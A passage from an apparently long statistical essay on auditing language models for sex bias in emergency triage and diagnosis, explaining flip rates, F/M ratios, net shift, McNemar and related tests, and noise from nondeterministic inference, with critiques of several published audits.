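Even so, the size of Claude's gap at age 25 is hard to justify. A consistent rule that sent almost every young man to the emergency room and almost no young women would need a cut-off between his risk and hers. In the Berlin figures, that is between roughly a 25% and a 60% chance of a dangerous cause, and few doctors would wait for a risk that high before sending a patient to the emergency room. This argument is rough, because the Berlin patients had confirmed papilledema and Wong's patient may not. The text also leaves out body weight, which matters a great deal for IIH. In the Minnesota county, the yearly rate of IIH among women aged 15 to 44 was 6.8 per 100,000 overall and 22.0 among those with obesity. Wong suggests that gender may have had an exaggerated effect because the models had so little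 other information and could not ask questions.

All 630 answers concern a single set of symptoms. Wong set the models to vary their answers slightly, so 30 runs give an estimate of how often Claude would refer this woman, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 21.3%. Another thousand runs would narrow that interval but would not show how often Claude would refer a woman with chest pain, or even one whose headache was described in other words. Likewise, the p-values are good evidence that the models respond to gender, but only in this case. At age 25, they are below 0.001 for Claude and GPT-5.4-mini and 0.011 for Gemini (the abstract wrongly puts all three below 0.001).

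### Deciding which pairs should match

Excluding sex-linked complaints does not remove complaints that both sexes have but that suggest different diseases in men and women. Wong's headache case includes no organ or condition on the exclusion lists, so it would stay in the audit.

Clinicians can also write vignettes in which sex should make no difference. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 50 such cases from 44 specialties, based on textbooks and guidelines under which the first diagnostic steps are the same for women and men. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times for each version of a case, and combined the answers into one list per sex. In 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, at least one diagnosis appeared on only one of the two lists.

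Those figures are less alarming than they look. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not compare two lists for the same sex, so some of the differences may be random. The lists also overlapped less when they raised the setting that makes answers more variable. Even if the first steps are the same for everyone, the likely diagnoses need not be in the same order, because a disease can be more common in one sex.

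Researchers can also ask the models whether gender matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) had models diagnose published cases and then judge whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, or necessary for it. These judgments show something about how a model treats gender, but they would be a poor basis for choosing audit pairs, because a model that had learned a false generalization about women would call gender relevant in the same cases where that generalization affects its answer.

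Human graders are a better choice. Pfohl and colleagues wrote a set of questions for them in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024). For each pair, graders judge whether the two answers should differ, whether they do, and whether together they show bias. A model can therefore fail by giving the same answer twice, as it would if it overlooked the woman's ECG in the example above.

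Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) used these questions in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*. Their Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset (PCAD) includes 84 pairs that vary the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis, but not gender. Three palliative care doctors graded GPT-4o's answers. In one pair, a dying patient in severe pain is White in one version and Hispanic in the other, and the question is whether to prescribe opioids. GPT-4o said yes both times, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three doctors said the answers should not have differed and that the pair showed bias.

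In 91% of their ratings, the doctors said the ideal answers should not differ. All three agreed on this for 67 of the 84 pairs, but most of that agreement could be chance. If each doctor had given this rating to a random 91% of pairs, all three would still have agreed on about 63. This is why kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.15. The doctors also disagreed about which pairs showed bias. A majority saw it in 15% of pairs, and at least one doctor saw it in 57%.

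An auditor can't apply the 91% figure to gender swaps, because it depends on what the pairs vary. Some of PCAD's pairs replace cancer with chronic kidney disease, and failing kidneys affect which opioids are safe. The auditor would need new ratings, preferably from clinicians who haven't seen the model's answers and so can't be swayed by them. Three doctors could hardly read all 9,346 pairs, but they could read a random sample, and the auditor could report the flip rate with and without the kinds of case the doctors dispute.

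It would also help to split the graders' first question into whether sex should change the likely diagnosis and whether it should change the urgency. For Wong's headache, a clinician could reasonably say that sex should change the likely diagnosis but not the urgency. For the 1.8 mm rise on the ECG, sex should change both, so a model that gave the woman and the man the same urgency would be wrong.

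## What do the flip rate and the F/M ratio measure?

All the measures in this section are calculated from three counts of matched pairs. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the ESI level the model gave the man from the level it gave the woman. F is the number of pairs with a positive difference, where the model rated the woman less urgent. M is the number with a negative difference, where it rated the man less urgent. N is the total number of pairs, including those with no difference.

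$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F+M}{N} \qquad \text{F/M ratio} = \frac{F}{M} \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{F-M}{N}$$

If a model flips 12 pairs out of 100, nine against the woman and three against the man, the flip rate is 12%, the F/M ratio is 3 and the net shift is 6%. The net shift is the difference between the number of flips against the woman and the number against the man, as a share of all pairs.

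Young and Matthews report the flip rate and the ratio but not the net shift. Anyone can work it out from the other two, writing R for the ratio:

$$\text{net shift} = \text{flip rate} \times \frac{R-1}{R+1}$$

Young and Matthews call F/M an "undertriage" ratio. The name can mislead, because the ratio compares the woman only with her male counterpart. Suppose the nurse in Boston had put Keisha at level 3, and a model puts Keisha at 3 and DeShawn at 2. The pair counts towards F, although the model agreed with the nurse about Keisha and gave DeShawn a more urgent level than the nurse's. Their separate measure, the undertriage gap, uses the nurse's rating as the reference. It is the share of women whom the model rates less urgent than the nurse did, minus the corresponding share of men. They stress that even this gap measures disagreement with a human rating and not harm to a patient.

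### Intervals from resampled pairs

Young and Matthews use the bootstrap to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each flip rate and ratio. A program draws 9,346 pairs at random from the 9,346 in the audit, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the flip rate and ratio for the new set, then repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The interval is usually the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

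The program has to draw whole pairs. If it drew single answers, it would often pick Keisha's without DeShawn's and have nothing to compare. If it drew the women and the men as separate groups, the women would be sicker than the men in some draws, and the interval would reflect differences in illness that the pairing had removed.

With this many pairs, the intervals are narrow, but they only show how much the results would vary with another draw of patients from the same records. They don't cover a different set of names, template or hospital. The flip rate also includes any flips that a model would produce even if the gender stayed the same.

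### The five models at baseline

The baseline results come from an instruction to act as an experienced triage nurse, with no advice about fairness or reasoning. In the table, a positive net shift means that the model rated women as less urgent than men on balance. Young and Matthews give an exact number of flips only for Gemini (1,098), so the counts for the other models are approximate, as is every model's split between F and M.

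| Model | Flip rate (95% interval) | F/M ratio (95% interval) | Woman less urgent (F) | Man less urgent (M) | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (11.4–12.7) | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | about 766 | about 356 | +4.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (11.1–12.4) | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | about 629 | about 469 | +1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (9.3–10.5) | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | about 487 | about 438 | +0.5% |
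| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (12.1–13.4) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | about 569 | about 618 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (42.8–44.8) | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | about 1,962 | about 2,132 | −1.8% |

Before running any model, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation, call a rate between 5% and 15% "concerning", and treat a rate above 15% as systematic bias. All five models exceed 5%, but only Nemotron exceeds 15%. Young and Matthews still conclude that all five show "systematic gender sensitivity", which uses "systematic" more loosely than their own thresholds do. The 5% threshold is also a convention chosen in advance, not a measurement of how often these models change their answers at random.

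They set no limit for the F/M ratio, and their limits for the flip rate don't depend on the direction of the flips. Nemotron is the only model in the top band, but DeepSeek's net shift is more than twice Nemotron's.

DeepSeek's flip rate of 12.0% is about 1,122 of the 9,346 pairs. Its F/M ratio of 2.15 means there were 2.15 flips against the woman for every flip against the man, so flips against the woman make up 2.15/3.15, or 68%, of the total. That is about 766 flips against the woman and 356 against the man. The difference of 410 is 4.4% of all pairs.

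Gemini flips almost as many pairs as DeepSeek, and their intervals for the flip rate overlap. But Gemini's flips split about 629 to 469, a difference of 160 pairs, or 1.7%. DeepSeek's lean against women is about two and a half times as large, which an auditor who looked only at flip rates would miss.

The F/M ratio can mislead on its own because it doesn't reflect how many pairs flip. Nemotron's ratio of 0.92 is closer to even than Gemini's 1.34, but its net shift is about as large, in the opposite direction, because it flips nearly four times as many pairs. Of its roughly 4,094 flips, about 1,962 go against the woman and 2,132 against the man, a difference of 170, or 1.8% of all pairs. Young and Matthews correctly describe Nemotron's asymmetry as small in absolute terms relative to its flip rate, but as a share of patients it is no smaller than the one for which they class Gemini as biased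 against women.

Putting the ends of the published ratio intervals into the formula gives a net shift of roughly 1.0% to 2.4% for Gemini and 0.4% to 3.0% for Nemotron, so the data can't show which is larger.

Mistral and Nemotron have the same F/M ratio, 0.92, but Mistral's net shift is less than a third of Nemotron's. Young and Matthews found no significant difference between the two ratios and conclude that a model's direction and its overall sensitivity are separate properties. I agree, but the number of patients disadvantaged depends on both.

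The missing denominator also affects a comparison with earlier work. Young and Matthews call the bias in *EQUITRIAGE* "substantially larger" than the Bordeaux researchers found, comparing ratios of 1.11 to 2.15 with a figure of 2.1%. The Bordeaux figure is how much more often identical patients got a less severe score when presented as female. If it is in percentage points, as it appears to be, it is much closer to a net shift than to a ratio. On that scale, Gemini (1.7%) is slightly below Bordeaux and DeepSeek (4.4%) is about double. Young and Matthews mention that the two studies measure different things, but only as one of several reasons for the gap, which may not exist for most of their models.

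Net shift isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero whenever F and M are equal, however many flips there are. The easiest fix is to publish F, M and N, so that readers can calculate all three measures.

Flips can also cancel between groups of patients. GPT-4.1-Nano has an overall ratio of 1.11, which Young and Matthews class as near parity because the interval includes 1. Its ratio is 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.16 for ages 45 to 64, and 1.68 for ages 65 and over. By the formula above, the net shift is about 1.1% against men in the youngest group and 2.4% against women in the oldest, which is more than Gemini's overall figure. The flip rates, at 9.6%, 10.8% and 9.4%, barely reflect this difference. The age results come without intervals, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but "near parity" is a poor description of a model that may lean against men in the youngest group and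 against women in the oldest.

### An earlier ratio that readers misunderstood

A similar ratio has caused trouble in medicine before. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 primary care physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist examines the heart by threading a thin tube into it. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70), with identical gowns, scripts and hand movements. The study also varied the type of chest pain (three), level of risk (two) and stress-test result (three), which made 144 versions of the case. Each physician saw only one version, so the study could not measure flips.

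The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. Schulman and colleagues summarised the gap as an odds ratio of 0.6, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 0.9. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{84.7/15.3}{90.6/9.4} \approx \frac{5.5}{9.6} \approx 0.6$$

Black and White patients had the same referral rates as women and men, 84.7% and 90.6%. The lower rate is about 7% less than the higher one, but newspapers reported that women and Black patients were 40% less likely to get a referral. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) uses the case as a well-known example and gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.93. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when the outcome is rare, below about 10%. Here most patients got a referral, so the two ratios differed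 widely.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a correction in the same journal that July. Their advice included reporting the absolute rates, according to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999). The journal's editors conceded that they had misled the press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Overstated Racism, Heart Disease Link, Journal Says*. Schulman and colleagues accepted that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, as California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* reported.

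Schwartz and her co-authors also objected to the pooling of groups. Physicians had referred 91% of patients in each of three groups: White men, Black men and White women. Only Black women had a lower rate, which Dartmouth Medical School gives as 78%, though the totals in the original study imply nearly 79%. The "effect of sex" averaged no difference among White patients with a gap of about 12 percentage points among Black patients. Only two actresses played the Black women, so something about their performances could have contributed to that gap. Schulman and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking the physicians to rate each patient's personality, and adjusting for the ratings did not change the main results.

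The precedent applies quite directly to gender-swap audits. When the answer is yes or no, the F/M ratio is the odds ratio that statisticians use for matched pairs. Suppose a model decides whether each member of 1,000 pairs needs an immediate ECG. It answers yes for both members of 900 pairs and no for both members of 70. In 20 pairs it answers yes only for the man, and in 10 only for the woman. The F/M ratio is 2, which a headline writer could turn into "AI twice as likely to neglect women". But the model orders the test for 920 men and 910 women, so a woman is about 1% less likely to get it.

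DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 can be misread in the same way. Young and Matthews describe the model as undertriaging female patients more than twice as often as male patients. This is correct if it means that DeepSeek rates the woman as less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. It does not mean that a woman is twice as likely as a man to get a low priority, since DeepSeek gives both members the same level in 88% of pairs. The ratio also does not show that the lower priority was wrong. Schwartz and her co-authors made a similar point about catheterization when they rejected the assumption that a referral was always the best care.

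The 1999 result is still serious, with a fall in referrals from 91% to 79% for Black women. The sex gap also looks larger when the same data are used to count patients *without* a referral, since 15.3% of women had none, 1.6 times the rate of 9.4% for men. The ratio depends on which outcome the researcher counts, but the gap is 5.9 percentage points either way.

### What both measures leave out

The flip rate, the F/M ratio and the net shift use only the sign of the difference between the two levels. A woman at level 3 whose counterpart is at level 2 counts the same as a woman at level 5 whose counterpart is at level 1. If a model has 100 flips that put the woman one level lower in urgency and 100 that put the man three levels lower, the ratio is 1 and the net shift is zero, although the men lose three times as many levels. Averaging the differences in level would reveal this, but the average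 treats a step from 4 to 5 as equal to a step from 1 to 2, even though a delay is much more dangerous for a level 1 patient, who needs resuscitation.

It also matters where on the scale the flips occur. The audit's original primary measure was the demographic parity difference, the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the model places at level 1 or 2. It reflects only changes that cross the line between levels 2 and 3. All five models were under the limit of 5 percentage points that Young and Matthews had set. Gemini's gap was 2.1 points and Nemotron's was 0.7, even though their net shifts are about the same size. Young and Matthews appear to have calculated the gap over both members of each pair, since it almost vanishes when they remove gender from the text. If so, Gemini's lean against women is concentrated at the line between levels 2 and 3, and most of Nemotron's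 lean against men occurs elsewhere on the scale.

The other loss happens before the model gives an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text, and Young and Matthews set the models to choose the most likely one at each step. In a simplified example, a model gives level 2 a probability of 90% for a man and 55% for the matched woman. It answers 2 for both, so the audit records no flip. For another pair, level 2 gets 51% and 49%, and level 3 gets the rest. The audit records a flip for this pair, although the gender words had a far smaller effect on it than on the first.

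A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many patients are close to a boundary between levels. The same model could have a flip rate of 5% on clear-cut cases and 20% on borderline ones without responding to gender any differently. This is one reason to compare flip rates only between models that have answered the same vignettes, as the five in *EQUITRIAGE* did.

Repeating each question with some randomness switched on can show some of the differences that a single answer misses. In Wong's headache test, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the emergency room more often for the 38-year-old man than for the woman, but the emergency room was the most common answer for both, so an audit that compared only the most common answers would have found no difference.

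Schulman and colleagues used a more direct method and asked the physicians for a probability as well as a decision. Before seeing the stress test results, the physicians put the chance of significant coronary disease at 69.2% on average for the men and 64.1% for the women. They were no less likely to order a stress test for the women, so their orders alone would have shown no effect of sex at that stage, even though their estimates differed by about five points. The lower estimate for women was not necessarily a mistake, because it agreed with the known prevalence of the disease.

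## What does McNemar's test add, and which comparison is it testing?

An F/M ratio above 1 can arise by chance. If a model's answer flips in ten pairs and six of the flips go against the woman, the ratio is 1.5, but ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads over a third of the time. McNemar's test quantifies this comparison with a p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if gender had no effect on the direction of the flips.

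The test needs a yes-or-no answer, so the auditor first divides the ESI levels into high urgency (1 or 2) and the rest. Each pair then falls into one of four cells. In this invented example, a model has rated 1,000 pairs.

| | Man at level 1 or 2 | Man at level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at level 1 or 2 | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| Woman at level 3, 4 or 5 | 60 | 450 | 510 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

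The 900 pairs in which both members get the same answer tell the auditor nothing about which gender the model favours. The test uses only the 100 unequal pairs. Let b be the number in which only the man gets high urgency (60), and c the number in which only the woman does (40). If gender has no effect on the direction, each unequal pair is equally likely to go either way. Then b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses, with a mean of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of half the square root of b + c. The test statistic is the distance of b from its mean, measured in standard deviations and squared:

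$$\chi^2 = \left(\frac{b-\frac{b+c}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{b+c}}\right)^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In the example, McNemar's statistic is 20²/100, or 4.0. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the result is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

In the same table, the model rates 51% of the men and 49% of the women as highly urgent. The 450 pairs in which both members get high urgency count towards both percentages and cancel out, so the two-point gap is (b − c)/N, or 20 out of 1,000. McNemar's test therefore also checks whether women and men get high urgency equally often, provided that no pair is missing an answer.

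An ordinary chi-square test treats the 1,000 women and 1,000 men as 2,000 unrelated patients. With rates of 51% and 49%, it gives a statistic of only 0.8 (p = 0.37). It misses the difference because it allows for the men happening to be sicker than the women, which the pairing has ruled out.

*EQUITRIAGE* does not give the four cells for any model, but it does give the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the rates at which the two genders are given high urgency. Gemini's gap is 2.1 points, or about 196 of 9,346 pairs. Its unequal pairs cannot outnumber its 1,098 flips, so its McNemar statistic must be at least 196²/1,098, or about 35. Nemotron's gap is 0.7 points, or about 65 pairs, and it has about 4,094 flips, so its statistic could be as low as 1. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether Nemotron gives the two genders high urgency at different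 rates. Both calculations are inferred from rounded figures and assume that the gap was calculated from both members of every pair.

### When there are few unequal pairs

The chi-square formula is an approximation. An auditor can instead add up the coin-toss probabilities directly:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the exact version of the test, and textbooks traditionally recommend it for small samples. For the 60 to 40 split, it gives p = 0.057, which is no longer significant.

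Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against ever using the exact version. They calculated each version's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. For a test at the 5% level, that rate should be about 5%. The exact version averaged 2%, which makes it more likely to miss real differences. The chi-square version averaged 4.3% and never went above 5.4%.

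They prefer a compromise called the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value above. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios they tested, and it detected real differences almost as well as the chi-square version. For the 60 to 40 split, it gives p = 0.046. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 unequal pairs. An auditor could adopt the same rule for small subgroups of patients. With a thousand flips, all the versions give practically the same answer.

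### Counting every flip

The sign test applies the same arithmetic to all flips, including those that don't cross the line between levels 2 and 3, with F and M in place of b and c:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(F-M)^2}{F+M} = (F+M)\left(\frac{R-1}{R+1}\right)^2$$

With the approximate counts from the baseline results, the McNemar statistic is about 150 for DeepSeek, 23 for Gemini and 7 for Nemotron. It is 2.6 for GPT-4.1-Nano and 2.0 for Mistral, both below the 5% critical value of 3.84. Young and Matthews do not report this test. They use bootstrap intervals for R, the F/M ratio, which exclude 1 for the same three models, so McNemar's test leads to the same conclusions here. Its advantage is that readers can calculate it by hand from F and M.

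Like the net shift, the statistic is zero when F and M are equal, whatever the flip rate. When Young and Matthews changed the gender words but kept the name, Gemini's answer flipped in 1,799 of the 9,346 pairs (19.2%). The ratio of F to M was 1.00, so the sign test statistic is practically zero.

A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores gender. The model may disadvantage women in some cases and men in others, or it may change its answers at random. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it only checks whether F and M differ.

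### The McNemar tests in *EQUITRIAGE* compare models

Young and Matthews do report McNemar tests, but these test whether two models' flip rates differ. They sort the pairs into those that both models flipped, those that only the first flipped, those that only the second flipped and those that neither flipped. Then b and c are the pairs that only one of the models flipped. Machine learning researchers usually use McNemar's test this way, to compare two systems on the same items.

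McNemar's statistic is 2188.4 for Gemini and Nemotron. Working backwards from the published flip rates gives roughly 3,550 pairs that only Nemotron flipped and roughly 550 that only Gemini flipped. For Gemini and DeepSeek, whose flip rates are 11.7% and 12.0%, the statistic is 0.3.

Neither the 2188.4 nor the 0.3 measures whether a model favours women or men. The sign test does, and it gives about 7 for Nemotron, so the 2188.4 is not overwhelming evidence that Nemotron favours one gender. The 0.3 also doesn't show that Gemini and DeepSeek lean equally against women. Young and Matthews compare the models' directions with a separate chi-square test on F and M, which gives 27.9 for these two.

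### Scales, diagnoses and the dental audit

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test accounts for how far apart the two answers are, which the sign test ignores. It ranks the differences by size and compares the total ranks on each side. In the earlier example of 100 one-level flips against women and 100 three-level flips against men, the sign test gives zero, but the Wilcoxon statistic is more than six standard deviations from its expected value under chance. If every flip is a single level, the two tests give the same result.

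Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used the Wilcoxon test to compare the triage levels, on a five-level scale, that models gave to male and female versions of emergency patients. Three of the seven models tested with a plain prompt showed a significant effect of sex: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. All three rated women as more urgent on average. Claude 3 Sonnet had the largest gap, with an average triage level of 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men.

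For answers with no order, such as diagnoses, the Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to any number of categories. It checks whether women and men receive each answer equally often. It can also detect patterns on an ordered scale that the sign test misses. Suppose a model puts women at level 3 whenever it puts the matched men at level 2 or 4. If those two cases are equally common, the upward and downward flips balance and the sign test finds no difference. The Stuart–Maxwell test would still detect one, because women get level 3 far more often. The test gives no direction, so the auditor then has to look at the table to see what the difference is.

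These tests all compare two answers per patient. When each patient has many versions, auditors often use a mixed model, a regression that gives each patient a separate baseline and estimates the effect of gender relative to it. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) used one in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*. They gave 705 panoramic dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every prompt described a 42-year-old non-smoker with private insurance and three weeks of intermittent discomfort at the back of the mouth, and only the sex and race labels changed. Each image had ten labelled versions, one for each sex in five racial groups, and two control versions without these labels.

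The models rated how invasive the treatment should be, how urgent the case was, how much pain relief the patient needed, the prognosis and their own confidence. Saravi and colleagues subtracted the control answer from each labelled answer and set a significance threshold of 0.01 because there were five outcomes. They first compared Gemini's female and male results with a Mann–Whitney test, which treats all the answers as unrelated. The p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03, so none met the threshold. A mixed-effects model then showed that Gemini recommended less invasive treatment for women (p < 0.001), gave them a worse prognosis (p < 0.001) and was less confident (p = 0.009).

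The reason is the same as in the invented table, where the ordinary test gave 0.8 and the paired test 4.0. Answers varied widely from one image to another, and the Mann–Whitney test counted this variation as noise. The mixed model removed it by comparing women and men on the same image.

Ignoring the grouping of answers by image can have two opposite effects. It loses the benefit of comparing each patient with a matched counterpart, which can hide a difference. It also counts several answers about one image as if they were about separate patients, which can exaggerate a difference. Saravi and colleagues warn about the second effect in their methods, noting that ignoring the grouping makes the standard errors too small, so results look more certain than they are. In this audit, the first effect was larger for Gemini.

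The second problem may partly remain. The mixed model gives each image its own baseline but assumes that the effect of sex is the same for every image. If sex affects Gemini's answers on some images but not others, the five female–male comparisons for one image are not independent, and the p-values are somewhat too small.

The effects are also tiny. Gemini's shift in invasiveness was 0.015 of a step on a five-point scale, equivalent to a net 15 women in every 1,000 moving down one step. Claude rated women's prognosis 0.043 of a step better than men's, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant effect of sex on any outcome. Saravi and colleagues had no dentist's answers for comparison, so the audit can't show whether women or men got better advice.

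### Repeated runs are not extra patients

The invented table could have come from 1,000 patients, or from 100 patients whose descriptions the auditor submitted ten times each, with the same answers every time. In the second case, only ten patients had unequal pairs, split six to four. The correct statistic is then 2²/10, or 0.4 (p = 0.53), but counting each repetition as a separate pair raises it to 4.0.

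For a conclusion about patients in general, the sample size is the number of patients, and Wong's headache test has only one. Several versions of the same patient still count as one patient. Lee and colleagues created 2,280 profiles, 12 for each of 190 patients. Each patient contributes six female–male pairs, one for each racial group, and their description of the Wilcoxon test doesn't mention any adjustment for this. If a patient's six differences had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 1,140 pairs would carry about as much information as 326 independent ones.

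One remedy is to average the differences within each case and then test those averages. In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews analyzed a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, both by pair and by case. The model rated pain 0.117 points higher on a ten-point scale for patients with Hispanic women's names than for those with White men's names. When they treated the 60 pairs as the sample, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.20. Those pairs came from only six cases, and when they treated the cases as the sample, the interval widened to 0.00 to 0.28.

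Young and Matthews tested the case averages with a sign-flip test, which compares the observed average with the averages produced by reversing the signs of the cases in every possible combination. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Even if all six cases have the same sign, two of the 64 combinations give an average at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or 0.031. Extra runs would not lower this minimum, so they based their main conclusions on a second set of 50 cases.

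### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 true null hypotheses at the 5% level can expect one false positive. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Young and Matthews used it in *EQUITRIAGE* for 20 comparisons between models, and 13 were significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0025.

Whether a result is significant depends on how many tests the auditor corrects for. Wong compared women and men at three ages in three models, which makes nine tests, but used a threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for only three. The result for Gemini at age 25 (p = 0.011) passes that threshold but would fail the threshold for nine tests, 0.0056. Nemotron's lean against men is also borderline. The sign test gives p = 0.008, which would pass a threshold of 0.01 for five models. But the published ratio of 0.92 is rounded,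 and unrounded values from 0.915 to 0.925 would give p-values from about 0.005 to 0.013.

*EQUITRIAGE* breaks down the baseline F/M ratio by eight types of complaint, five racial groups, three age bands and five ESI levels, which makes 105 ratios across five models. Even if no model were biased toward either gender in any group, about five ratios would differ significantly from 1 by chance. A Bonferroni threshold for 105 tests requires a McNemar statistic of about 12.2. Among patients the nurses had assigned to ESI level 1, Gemini's flips split 75 to 37 against women, which gives a statistic of 12.9, just above the threshold.

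By contrast, Young and Matthews say the overall figure hides a reversal for Asian patients, for whom GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio is 0.77. If Asian patients are about as common in the sample as in the hospital's records (4.4%), that ratio comes from about 50 flips, split roughly 22 to 28. McNemar's statistic for that split is below 1, so there is no good evidence of a reversal.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict with hundreds of tests. For the pain audit's 1,386 comparisons, Young and Matthews instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among results declared significant. Before correction, 25 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, though chance alone could have produced up to 69 on average. None remained significant after correction.

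### How many pairs an audit needs

The pain audit also gives a formula for the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level:

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} = 2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is their number. For flips, each one against the woman counts as +1 and each one against the man as −1, so the standard deviation is close to 1 and the average is (R − 1)/(R + 1). Gemini's ratio R is 1.34, which gives an average of 0.145, so n must be (2.80/0.145)², or about 370 flips. At a flip rate of 11.7%, getting that many flips requires about 3,200 pairs.

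The table gives the same calculation for the other models. It shows what a new audit would need to detect a ratio of the size Young and Matthews found.

| Model | F/M ratio | Flips needed | Flips in *EQUITRIAGE* | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | about 60 | about 1,122 | about 500 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | about 370 | 1,098 | about 3,200 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 | about 2,900 | about 925 | about 29,000 |
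| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 | about 4,500 | about 1,187 | about 36,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | about 4,500 | about 4,094 | about 10,000 |

Mistral and Nemotron have the same ratio, but only Nemotron's is significant, because Nemotron made more than three times as many flips. Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano may lean slightly in either direction, but 9,346 pairs were too few to tell. With about 925 flips, the audit could reliably detect a lean against women in GPT-4.1-Nano only if the ratio was about 1.2 or more.

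A high flip rate can make a lean harder to detect. Flips that a model makes at random split about evenly between F and M, so they increase F + M without changing F − M much, and the statistic falls.

An effect must be much larger to be detected in a subgroup than in the full sample. A type of complaint that makes up an eighth of the sample has about 1,170 pairs, and a model with Gemini's flip rate would flip about 137 of them. With that many flips, the test can reliably detect only a ratio of 1.6 or more, so it would probably show no significant difference in a subgroup where women fared only as badly as in Gemini's overall result.

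## How many answers would change if the patient's sex had not?

If an auditor submits Keisha's description twice, word for word, a model may put her at level 3 the first time and level 2 the second. The share of identical pairs that flip is called the noise floor. A 12% flip rate on gender-swapped pairs is evidence that the swap changes answers if the floor is 0.4%, but not if the floor is also 12%.

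### Why a model changes its answer to identical text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperatures above zero, the software picks at random but favours tokens with high scores, so answers can be expected to vary. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which should give the same answer every time.

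In practice it doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from very long sums, and a server processes many customers' requests in batches. The batch size affects the order of the additions, so Keisha's scores depend slightly on how busy the service is when her description arrives. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch next time.

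These differences are tiny and change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), but one changed token can change the rest of the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that answers can also diverge when a server reuses saved work from an earlier request with the same opening, even if it handles every request alone. Audits are probably exposed to this, since all their requests open with the same instructions.

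*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding matters less for models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and for short answers. An auditor therefore can't reuse a noise floor measured on another model, or on another set of patients with fewer borderline cases.

### What noise does to the flip rate, the ratio and the net shift

Suppose a model answers level 2 with probability 0.9 and level 3 with probability 0.1 for every patient, regardless of gender. The woman gets level 3 and the man level 2 in 9% of pairs (0.1 × 0.9), and the reverse happens in another 9%. So 18% of pairs flip even though gender has no effect on the model's answers.

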